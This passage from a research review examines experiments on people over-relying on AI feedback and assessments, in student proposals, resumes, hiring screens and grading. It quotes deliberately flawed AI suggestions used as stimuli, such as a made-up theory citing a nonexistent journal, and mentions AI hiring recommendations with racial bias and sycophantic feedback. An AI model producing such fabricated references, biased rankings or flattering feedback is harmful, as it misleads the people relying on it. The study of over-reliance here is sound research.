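|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | It offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references | "Support your hypothesis with sequential effort theory", citing a journal that does not exist |
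| Decontextualisation | It recommended an irrelevant source of data | "Add national figures on school transport to strengthen the analysis" |
| Invalid inference | It drew a logically wrong conclusion from possible results | "If the two groups' scores do not differ, conclude that attempting problems first works better" |
| Genre mismatch | It recommended a structure that does not suit a proposal | "Begin with a long history of mathematics teaching and state your hypothesis at the end" |

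Tao and colleagues checked 152 of the suggestions by hand. All 76 that were meant to be flawed had the intended flaw, but five of the 76 that were meant to be sound also had some fault.

Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. In one, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. In another, 64 students did the same and wrote a brief reason for each decision. The remaining 62 used an interface modelled on commercial chatbots, where they first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions.

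| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who gave no reasons made the right decision on about 4.6 of the eight suggestions on average. They could have got four right by accepting every suggestion unread. Students who had to give reasons got about 5.8 right. They were less likely to accept each of the four flawed suggestions and no less likely to accept sound ones, so the requirement reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

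Nearly a third of the students who gave no reasons accepted all eight suggestions, typically spending about seven seconds on each. The proportion was half as large among students who had to give reasons, though that difference could be due to chance. The difference also cannot explain the whole improvement. The published figures imply that, among students who did not accept all eight, those who gave no written reasons accepted about 49% of flawed suggestions and those who gave them accepted about 30%. This comparison is rough because the remaining students in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

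Among students with the chatbot-style interface, 32.3% chose to accept every suggestion, hardly more than the 30.8% among students who decided on each of the eight suggestions separately. Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to make students more selective. The convenience of a single button therefore seems to explain little of why students in this class accepted everything. The two groups could not be compared further because a configuration error allowed students with the chatbot-style interface who chose "some" to select only one suggestion. As a result, the experiment cannot show how well people using an ordinary chatbot interface separate good suggestions from bad.

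Students who gave no reasons accepted most of the flawed suggestions despite the warning about mistakes. But every group saw the warning, so these students might have accepted even more without it.

### What students wrote about the flawed suggestions

The students who had to explain themselves wrote 256 comments on flawed suggestions. When they accepted one, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a rule of thumb, such as that more references strengthen an argument or that more data makes findings more credible. These rules are often sensible, but here they led students to accept a nonexistent theory or data unrelated to their question. Some who accepted the unsuitable structure merely repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the flow.

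Some students rejected a flawed suggestion for the wrong reason. In 24 comments, students rejected the fabricated theory because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it, and 18 of those comments gave no other reason. Only 14 comments mentioned a factual error. One student tried to verify the theory and thought the journal's name sounded invented, while others knew enough about learning to see that the claim was wrong. A student who rejects a theory only because it contradicts her position might also reject a genuine counterargument that would improve her proposal. The acceptance rates therefore overstate how well students recognised the flaws.

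They did better with the invalid inference. In 22 comments they identified the faulty logic, and in eight they called the suggestion unnecessary. A reader can find a logical error by thinking through the suggestion, but she must look up a reference or already know the field to discover that it is false.

Tao and colleagues suggest that requiring students to give reasons may mostly help those who already know the subject, and so widen the gap between them and their classmates. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of students' knowledge. The requirement also did not guarantee much thought, since some students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion.

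It is also unclear why giving reasons helped. The extra time spent writing may have helped, or being asked for a reason may have hinted that some suggestions were wrong. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion alone explains the result, since students did not become more likely to reject sound suggestions. But a hint could also make students read more carefully, which would help them reject flawed suggestions and keep sound ones. The researchers propose a further comparison with students who spend the same time writing something that involves no evaluation, to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of extra time.

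Among students who did not accept everything, those who gave reasons took about three minutes longer over the eight suggestions. On average, students who gave reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion than those who did not. That is worth the extra time when half the advice is wrong, but current models make such errors far less often. If one suggestion in eight were flawed and students accepted flawed suggestions at the same rates, requiring reasons would prevent about one bad acceptance for every four students.

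The high share of planted flaws also means that 65% does not estimate how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use. The results come from an ungraded activity in one course where classes regularly discussed generative AI. Students may be more careful with graded work, or less careful in a course without any discussion of AI's limits.

### When the prompts stop

Even good suggestions may leave an author dependent on them. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 1,625 students in ten courses who reviewed learning materials written by other students. For four weeks, an automated system checked each review and prompted the student to improve it if it was too general or lacked detail. The system used fixed rules and measures of similarity between texts, not a chatbot.

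The researchers then randomly assigned the students to four groups for the next four weeks. One kept the prompts, one lost them, one got a self-monitoring checklist instead, and one had both. According to *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* (Hedrih, 2024), a news report on the study, students who lost the prompts wrote shorter reviews that were less relevant to the material and more like their own earlier comments. The system flagged their reviews for revision more often, although these students did not spend significantly less time on their reviews.

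Darvishi and colleagues concluded that students tended to rely on the AI without learning from it. They found that the checklist could help make up for the missing prompts but was less effective than the prompts. Hedrih, however, describes the reviews by students who had only the checklist as about as poor as those by students with no help. Adding the checklist to the prompts brought no significant improvement.

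The design probably exaggerates how much the students depended on help. Several of the measures, such as repetition of earlier comments, covered faults the prompts told students to correct, so students who still had the prompts would do better on those measures even if a teacher saw little difference between the reviews. All students also had prompts during the first four weeks, so the study could not compare those who lost them with students who had never had them. Students may have learned something from the prompts even if their reviews got worse without them.

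This dependence differs from over-reliance as defined earlier, because the students were not following wrong advice. A grant applicant who always asks a chatbot to find gaps in her budget may get good answers every time and still become worse at finding them herself.

AI help can also make reviews worse while it is available. In *AI-prompted peer feedback*, students who had an AI coach while commenting on other students' work asked fewer reflective questions and followed the criteria less closely than students without one. Some said they had put the coach's approval ahead of their own judgement. But students sometimes pay less attention to AI. In *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, only 9% of suggestions led to revisions.

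### Trust and improvement can point in different directions

*Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing the source of feedback changes how students see it. The study's 91 psychology undergraduates rated feedback from AI, feedback from human teaching assistants, and human feedback that AI had improved, first without knowing the source and again after learning it.

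Students generally considered the AI feedback and the feedback written jointly by a human and AI more useful and more objective than the purely human feedback. When they learned the sources, only the AI feedback came to seem less genuine, and the jointly written feedback kept its good ratings. Students always rated the feedback blind first, so rating it a second time might have changed their answers, but that would probably have affected all three kinds of feedback rather than only the AI feedback.

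Students' trust in feedback varied with the kind of experience they had with AI. Those who had used AI for education were better at identifying AI feedback and trusted all three kinds of feedback more. Those with more general experience of AI found feedback less useful and less credible.

The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it cannot show whether students who found AI comments less genuine would have been less likely to follow them.

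Ratings can also be a poor guide to which feedback helps most. *Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich and colleagues, 2025) found that students considered teacher feedback less fair and harder to accept than feedback from other students or a language model, and were less willing to revise in response to it. But teacher feedback improved their scientific argumentation and the formal quality of their work the most, while the language model's feedback produced the smallest improvement overall. A university that chose a feedback system based on students' preferences could therefore choose the least effective one.

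Trust can also grow within a single writing session. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes with GPT-4.1 available. Before each new request to the model, participants rated how confident they were that they could complete the essay alone and how much they trusted the model to support them. Over the session, confidence generally fell and trust rose.

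Writers who lost confidence were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly, while those who lost confidence and then regained it asked for more review and feedback. Asking for an assessment may be better for a writer's confidence than asking for a rewrite, but the writers chose their own requests, and those who were regaining confidence may have preferred to do their own editing. Everyone had access to the model, so the study cannot separate the model's effect on confidence from the effect of struggling with a timed essay.

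### Better drafts and more jobs

Following AI suggestions can also improve a document. *ChatGPT as an automated writing evaluation tool* (Ding, Zou and Kohnke, 2025) compared two classes of graduate students in Hong Kong who wrote short literature reviews in English, their second language. One class, of 30 students, revised their drafts using only ChatGPT's feedback. The other, of 47, received ChatGPT's comments after an experienced writing teacher had edited them and added his own advice. The researchers marked the first and final drafts out of five on each of six aspects, without knowing which drafts were which.

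| Average gain from first to final draft | ChatGPT only | ChatGPT and teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Organisation | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Content | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| All six aspects, out of 30 | 3.27 | 4.19 |

Students who received feedback only from ChatGPT raised their total mark from 17.67 to 20.93. Their grammar, tone, spelling and punctuation, and reference formatting clearly improved. Their organisation improved slightly, and their gain in content could have been due to chance. Students who also had the teacher's help improved significantly in all six aspects.

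The evidence that the teacher added something is weaker than these results suggest. When Ding and colleagues compared the two classes' gains directly, only the difference in grammar was statistically significant, and barely so. One such result among six aspects could easily arise by chance. An advantage in grammar is also unexpected, since the teacher had concentrated on structure and relevance.

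Both classes revised with feedback, so part of each gain may come from having a second chance at the draft rather than from the feedback. The paper also overstates the improvement in the ChatGPT-only class. It reports a standardised effect of 2.88, but that figure is the standard deviation of the gains. Dividing the average gain by it gives an effect of about 1.1, which is still large.

The study also shows that students can accept good advice without fixing the problem it identifies. The teacher told one student to narrow her topic and state its context. The student added that her paper was about university students, but the topic remained too broad. Other students, asked about the advantages and disadvantages of digital tools, added only advantages. These revisions would all count as successes if measured only by whether students accepted the suggestions.

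A much larger experiment tracked whether people got work after writing their resumes. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in June and July 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, got a writing tool as they filled in the profile that served as their resume. The tool underlined spelling and grammar errors, suggested corrections, and gave advice on clarity, tone and style, but it did not tell people whether their resume was good.

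The main analysis covered 194,700 people whose profiles the platform had approved. In their first month, about 3.1% of those without the tool found work, compared with 3.3% of those with it. That is an 8% increase in the chance of being hired (plausibly 3% to 13%), or about one extra person hired for every 400 offered the tool. People with the tool did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so their better resumes probably caused the increase. The platform did not base its recommendations on writing quality, so the increase is unlikely to come from a screening model scoring its own prose higher.

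Employers seem to have been equally happy with the workers they hired from both groups, rating them at about 8.84 out of ten on average. But only about one in 14 hires in the group with the tool was an extra one, so the average could look the same even if employers were somewhat less happy with those workers. Van Inwegen and colleagues calculate that their results would be surprising if the extra workers had been a full standard deviation (2.34 points) worse, but a smaller drop in quality remains possible. Workers who got jobs with the tool's help may also have taken them from other applicants, and the experiment could not measure how often this happened.

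The tool improved spelling most for the weakest spellers and made no difference for those in the top half. It also improved spelling more for people in countries where English is not the main language than for people in English-speaking countries, though van Inwegen and colleagues could not establish whether the gain in hiring differed between the two groups.

Accepting every spelling correction from a reliable tool usually works well, because most words have a correct spelling. Advice on style is less clear-cut. A separate grammar checker found more "style" errors in resumes written with AI help, but among people without that help, those with more of these errors were slightly more likely to be hired. Employers may not mind what a program marks as a style error, and may even like it.

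### Choosing among business advice

Open-ended advice requires more judgement. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, a randomly chosen group of whom could use an AI business assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and answered questions about the entrepreneur's own business. Such questions often have no agreed right answer.

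The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. In an earlier version, Otis and colleagues estimated the loss at about 8%.

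Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different advice. According to *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review that discusses the experiment, stronger performers were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, while weaker performers were more likely to follow generic recommendations. This looks like what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the cost of following the wrong advice.

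The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in results, because the researchers assigned access to the assistant at random but the entrepreneurs chose which advice to follow. A struggling business may have had too little money to carry out the more specific ideas, or its owner may have followed good advice badly.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these losses with studies in which AI helped weaker performers most. It cites Noy and Zhang, who found that ChatGPT helped less able professional writers more than stronger ones. In those studies, the AI either passed on expertise that weaker users lacked or did work it was reliably good at, but in the Kenyan experiment users had to decide for themselves which advice to accept.

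The resume experiment fits this explanation, since weaker spellers could benefit from corrections without much expertise. Feedback on a grant proposal includes both corrections like these and advice that takes expertise to judge. An inexperienced applicant may gain the most from corrections to her grammar, but may also be the least able to tell whether a proposed change to her research design is good.

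### Real stakes and final outcomes

Tao and colleagues knew which suggestions were flawed, but their students had little to lose from a bad choice. An applicant whose salary depends on a proposal may check each suggestion more carefully, but she may also be short of time and reluctant to reject anything that might help. The small payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments are only a limited guide, because a question about a film is very different from a proposal that took months to write.

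Tao and colleagues also did not grade the revised proposals, so they measured how many flawed suggestions students accepted but not how much those suggestions harmed the proposals. The harm could vary greatly by flaw. A funder might overlook an irrelevant data source but treat an invented reference as misconduct.

The field experiments have the opposite weakness. Van Inwegen and colleagues knew who got hired, but they saw only the finished resumes, not which suggestions jobseekers received, accepted or rejected. Some jobseekers may have followed bad suggestions while others gained enough from good ones to raise the average. Otis and colleagues could link business results to the advice people followed, but nobody had marked that advice as right or wrong beforehand.

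To study both the choices and their consequences, researchers would need to follow authors from the first draft to the final decision. Because planting false references in real grant applications would be unethical, they could instead record the suggestions that applicants get from an ordinary chatbot and ask a random half of the applicants to write down why they accepted or rejected each one. Specialists could later judge the suggestions without knowing which ones the applicants had accepted, and the researchers could compare the funder's decisions for the two groups. They would need a great many applicants, since even the resume experiment, with nearly half a million jobseekers, left the size of its effect uncertain.

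## Experiments with teachers, recruiters and reviewers who see an AI assessment

Recruiters, reviewers and teachers can also follow a wrong AI assessment. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask people to judge documents with and without an AI assessment. Some researchers deliberately make some of the assessments wrong or biased. Others use a real model's recommendations and compare people's decisions with experts' decisions.

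The basic measure in these experiments is how far people's judgments move towards the AI's assessment. If half of recruiters would interview a candidate after reading only his resume, and 80% would do so when an AI also recommends him, the shift is 30 percentage points. A shift alone does not show over-reliance, because the recommendation may have been right.

### Anchoring on the first mark

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that people see first to pull their own estimate towards it. A teacher who sees a mark of 66 before she reads an essay may start from 66 and adjust too little, or notice mainly the passages that fit such a mark. Researchers can measure this by giving two randomly chosen groups of teachers the same essay with different AI marks:

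anchoring index = (M_high − M_low) / (A_high − A_low).

A_high and A_low are the two AI marks, and M_high and M_low are the average marks the teachers in each group then give. An index of 0 means the teachers ignored the AI's mark, and 1 means their average marks differed by as much as the AI marks did. If the AI marks were 60 and 70 and the teachers' averages were 63 and 67, the index would be 0.4.

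If teachers anchor on an AI's marks, its compressed range could carry over into official marks. By Kay and colleagues' estimates, ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay worth 50 and about 67 to one worth 80. A teacher who settled halfway between her own marks and the AI's would give 58 and 73.5, shrinking a gap of 30 marks to about 15. She would still rank the essays correctly and feel that both marks were her own.

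If teachers moved their marks closer to an AI mark they had seen, the model would look more accurate than it is. Two teachers who saw the same AI mark would also agree more with each other, so their agreement would be a poor check on the result. A fair test of a model's marking needs marks from people who have not seen the model's.

In most of the hiring and proposal experiments below, the AI recommended accepting or rejecting an applicant or proposal instead of giving a mark. The experiments show how far people follow AI, but not how much of the effect is due to anchoring.

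### Biased recommendations about job candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in an AI's hiring recommendations. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 American adults recruited online, who were not professional recruiters. For each decision, participants read a job description and the resumes of five men. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Earlier raters had judged the other four men's work histories to be of similar quality. Names and memberships of student or cultural organisations indicated each man's race.

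Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other. They did this once without AI, then three times with AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order.

The researchers chose the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had preferred White candidates in a simulated screening, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the AI recommended only the White candidates or only the non-White candidates. The table shows how often the AI's recommendations, and then people's choices, favoured White candidates.

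| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
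| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the bias was moderate, people's choices matched the AI's to within about six percentage points. When it was severe, people resisted a little but still favoured the AI's preferred group in 85% to 91% of decisions. The analysis left out the 15% of decisions in which people chose the unqualified candidate. Since the AI never recommended him, leaving these out removed some cases where people ignored its advice and may slightly exaggerate how closely they followed it.

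The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants lost almost nothing in any single decision by following the AI, and its recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie. People might resist more if an AI recommended a clearly weaker candidate. But the harm from this bias builds up over many decisions, as equally qualified applicants get unequal chances, and human involvement did little to prevent it here. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop does not solve this problem.

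To look for things that might weaken the effect, Wilson and colleagues gave some participants an implicit association test before they screened resumes and gave it to others afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. People who took it first made choices that were about 13 percentage points less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Taking the test first did not detectably change how closely people followed the AI.

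People with a low opinion of the AI were sometimes still influenced by it. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, people who rated its advice as poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 points when severe bias fitted common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice stereotypical bias more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after they had finished.

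Hiring experience made no detectable difference either, though few of these participants were likely to be experts. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI could end up accepting inconsistent recommendations.

### Why a better AI may get less scrutiny

A recruiter has less reason to read a resume closely when the AI is usually right. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, expresses this as a model. Let P be the probability that a candidate is suitable, given the AI's score, and let C be the cost of a careful check, as a fraction of the value of a right decision. The recruiter checks only if

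C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C.

A more accurate AI pushes P towards 0 or 1 for more candidates, so the recruiter checks fewer of them.

Suppose a recruiter finds a check worthwhile only when the AI's chance of error exceeds 20%. She checks the verdicts of an AI that is right 75% of the time, but accepts those of an AI that is right 85% of the time. In the model, a check always reveals the right answer, so she makes no mistakes with the worse AI but is wrong 15% of the time with the better one. Real checks miss some errors. In this example, the worse AI leads to better decisions only if checking corrects more than 40% of its errors without adding new ones.

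Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform. Each decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications were based on people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

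Some recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision. The table covers the other 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy and time figures for recruiters with AI combine the average for those without it and the estimated effect of each AI.

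| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the AI | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They were also right slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was clearer on a ten-point scale that took account of how confident they were in each decision, but the evidence was still borderline (p of 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

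Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so there is little sign that good advice made them less careful than usual, and "falling asleep" may be the wrong description. The evidence is clearer that recruiters took more time when they knew the AI was often wrong.

Retelling has also exaggerated the results of Dell'Acqua's experiment. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account, from his book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were correct about two percentage points more often than those without AI, and even that gain could be due to chance.

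The recruiters made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Those who used the 85% AI were right 74% of the time, but they would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. The published averages imply that they accepted about 78% of the AI's right recommendations and 48% of its wrong ones. In every 100 applications, they therefore rejected right advice about 18 times and accepted wrong advice about seven times.

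For the 75% AI, the same calculation implies that people followed 69% of its right recommendations and only 5% of its wrong ones. That seems too good for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the low rate at which this group followed the AI should be interpreted with some caution.

Recruiters with more hiring experience gained more from the 75% accurate AI than less experienced ones did (3.1 percentage points compared with 0.4), but less from the nearly perfect AI (10.9 points compared with 16.8). Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helps when the advice is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly always right.

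People have less incentive to check an AI's work as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research finding that the amount an employer would have to pay people to keep checking an AI rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a recruiter takes 30 seconds to check each recommendation and catches every error. She finds an error every two minutes on average if one recommendation in four is wrong, but only every twelve and a half minutes if one in 25 is wrong.

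Current models may already be highly accurate on easy comparisons. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified of two artificial resumes in 96% of pairs. Real applicants are rarely so easy to rank, so a recruiter who checks less carefully because the AI gets the obvious cases right may miss its errors on the close ones.

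### Written reasons and the screening of proposals

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI recommendation is more persuasive when it comes with reasons. In this field experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries should pass the first round of a global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports projects with social aims. Some worked without AI, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale that included probabilities.

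Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI gave reasons, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

A screener can check an AI's claim about an objective criterion against the application. If the AI wrongly finds no working prototype in an entry, for instance, the entry may show one. A fluent explanation of why an idea is not innovative enough is harder to disprove, and a screener with only a vague impression of the idea may adopt the AI's reasons as her own.

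Records of mouse movements fit this account fairly well. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, people who engaged more with the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if they saw a rationale. When the grounds were subjective, people who engaged more agreed with the AI more often, and this pattern was strongest among those who saw no rationale. People chose how closely to read, so these patterns do not prove that closer reading caused them to agree or disagree.

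In a later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, but made no better decisions than when it gave only a recommendation. This suggests that the reasons did not help them recognise good advice. There were also signs that the reasons might lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

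Accounts of the paper differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. According to one abstract, AI recommendations improved on human screening with or without rationales, while iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes a version in which only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The standard of quality is also debatable, because experts can be wrong about which unusual ideas will succeed. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a decision counted as right if it matched the judgement of four human experts.

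The experiment assigned rationales at random, so it is good evidence that adding one caused people to defer more on subjective criteria. It is weaker evidence that fluency was the cause, because the rationale also added content, length and stated probabilities, any of which might have persuaded people. Lane and colleagues report that people were more likely to agree when a rationale was persuasive and when the AI's reasons were consistent across criteria. That consistency deserves little weight, since one model wrote all the reasons. A better test of fluency would give screeners rationales with the same content and length, some fluent and some clumsy.

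Two studies of other tasks give conflicting evidence on whether explanations make people defer more to AI. *LLM narrative explanations do not improve decision accuracy* (2026) reports a large experiment on classification tasks. Explanations made people rely more on AI, even when it was wrong, and did not make them more accurate. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. But eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. A reviewer might likewise read the AI's account of a proposal instead of reading parts of the proposal itself.

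### Help with reviews and marks

An AI can also help a reviewer improve her comments without recommending a verdict. In the studies of student peer feedback described earlier, this help sometimes made reviews worse, and sometimes reviewers mostly ignored it. Specialist grant reviewers know far more about the proposed work than students know about a classmate's essay, so they may be better at rejecting bad suggestions. But in the MIT Solve experiment, AI rationales influenced experts no less than other screeners, so expertise may not be enough when the AI comments on matters of judgement.

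Teachers have a strong motive to use AI marks. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who gives 200 words of feedback on each of fifty 1,500-word essays reads and writes a total of 85,000 words for a single assignment. Some course management software already offers AI grading with one click.

The hiring and proposal experiments apply to teachers only by analogy. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose between equally good candidates. Essays differ in quality, so a teacher who reads them can see evidence that an AI's mark is wrong and may be harder to sway. The results from MIT Solve suggest that she would more readily reject an AI's mistaken claim about whether an essay cites its sources than its opinion that the argument lacks originality.

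To measure over-reliance on AI marks, an experiment would need to show teachers some marks known to be wrong, ideally with the range compression common in models' marks. It could also vary whether the mark comes with comments, since a well-written paragraph might persuade a teacher to keep a mark she would have changed if she had seen only the number. Comparing new and experienced teachers would show whether experience protects against such mistakes or, as with Dell'Acqua's recruiters, also leads people to reject good advice.

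### When advice helps and when people ignore it

AI help improved average performance in the two main experiments that could measure it. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with AI help were more accurate than those who worked alone, by about six percentage points across all three levels of AI quality. Much of that gain came from the nearly perfect AI, which employers can't expect to have. In the MIT Solve experiment, AI recommendations without explanations also brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts' judgements.

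The recruiters with the nearly perfect AI are the clearest case of under-reliance. They knew that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time and had eight practice rounds to test this, but they still rejected about 15% of its advice. Nearly all of those rejections were mistakes.

AI may also be useful when it collects evidence for people to judge. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. More offers are not necessarily better decisions, and the AI gave no assessment for recruiters to follow. But an employer worried about over-reliance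 could use AI this way and let recruiters form their own opinions.

### How decision-makers differ from authors

Authors and decision-makers can check different things. A job seeker knows whether an AI has misunderstood her work history, while a recruiter sees only what is on the resume. The recruiter can compare that resume with dozens of others, but may not have time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, and Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute for each resume.

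Decision-makers also have less reason to check for wrongful rejections than for wrongful acceptances. A recruiter who follows an AI's advice to interview an unsuitable candidate wastes her own time and may notice the mistake. If she follows its advice to reject a good one, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and the recruiter will probably never know. This makes the MIT Solve result more worrying, because AI help increased rejections there.

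A person's incentives may discourage her from asking how an AI reached its assessment. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers. They could ask why an AI rated one borrower as riskier than another, and the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the decision. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on loans being repaid. A recruiter whose employer rewards speed might avoid asking about an AI's recommendations for similar reasons. An author has more to gain from knowing why an AI criticised her proposal, though she may be less curious about why the AI praised it.

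Decision-makers see enough cases to learn something about a model's errors. A teacher with 50 AI-marked essays can notice that nearly all of them received a mark in the 60s, which a student with one essay cannot see. Some patterns, such as the moderate racial bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, are too weak for one person to notice, but an employer could find them by comparing the AI's recommendations across hundreds of applicants.

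Seeing many cases is less useful if the decision-maker never learns which assessments were wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got feedback on both acceptances and rejections during practice, but on the job, recruiters normally see only how the people they hired perform. Proposal reviewers can also lack feedback on rejections. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that gives each application a probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". If staff looked closely only at the applications marked for review, they would never find a good one that the tool had failed. Reading a random sample of the failed applications would give them some idea of how often the tool rejects good ones.

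## Surveys, classroom observation and usage records

In most of the experiments, researchers could check the AI's advice because they had planted the errors or because each question had a known answer. People rarely have such a standard in ordinary use. They also choose when to ask for feedback, and they can close the chat without accepting or rejecting anything. Surveys, classroom studies and records of real conversations show how people behave under these conditions, but most cannot show whether people were right to believe the AI.

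### What students and researchers say about AI feedback

Researchers surveyed 6,960 students at four major Australian universities between August and October 2024. According to Open Forum's *How students use* (2025), 49% used AI for feedback on their university work, which could mean asking for a draft's strengths and weaknesses, suggested edits or further ideas. These students found AI feedback about as helpful as their teachers' but trusted it much less.

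| Share of students who called the feedback | AI | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 84% | 82% |
| Trustworthy | 60% | 90% |

If both rows describe the same students, at least 24% found AI feedback helpful without finding it trustworthy. Trust among all students is probably lower than 60%, because 28% of those who did not use AI for feedback gave distrust as a reason. The same percentage of non-users said they had not known that AI could give feedback.

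One student was sceptical of AI feedback because it seemed to confirm what the student already thought. Such scepticism is a sensible response to possible sycophancy, but the survey does not show how common it was.

Students can also find feedback clear without believing it is right. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence-Generated Feedback for Pharmacy Students*, 148 students judged AI comments on drafts of an assignment to evaluate published research. Depending on the section of the assignment, 61.5% to 76.2% agreed that the comments were clear, but only 34.5% to 54.2% agreed that they were accurate. Agreement was lowest for comments on how widely a study's results apply, which takes more judgement than most of the assignment. These ratings do not establish how accurate the comments were, since some students may have disagreed with comments that were right.

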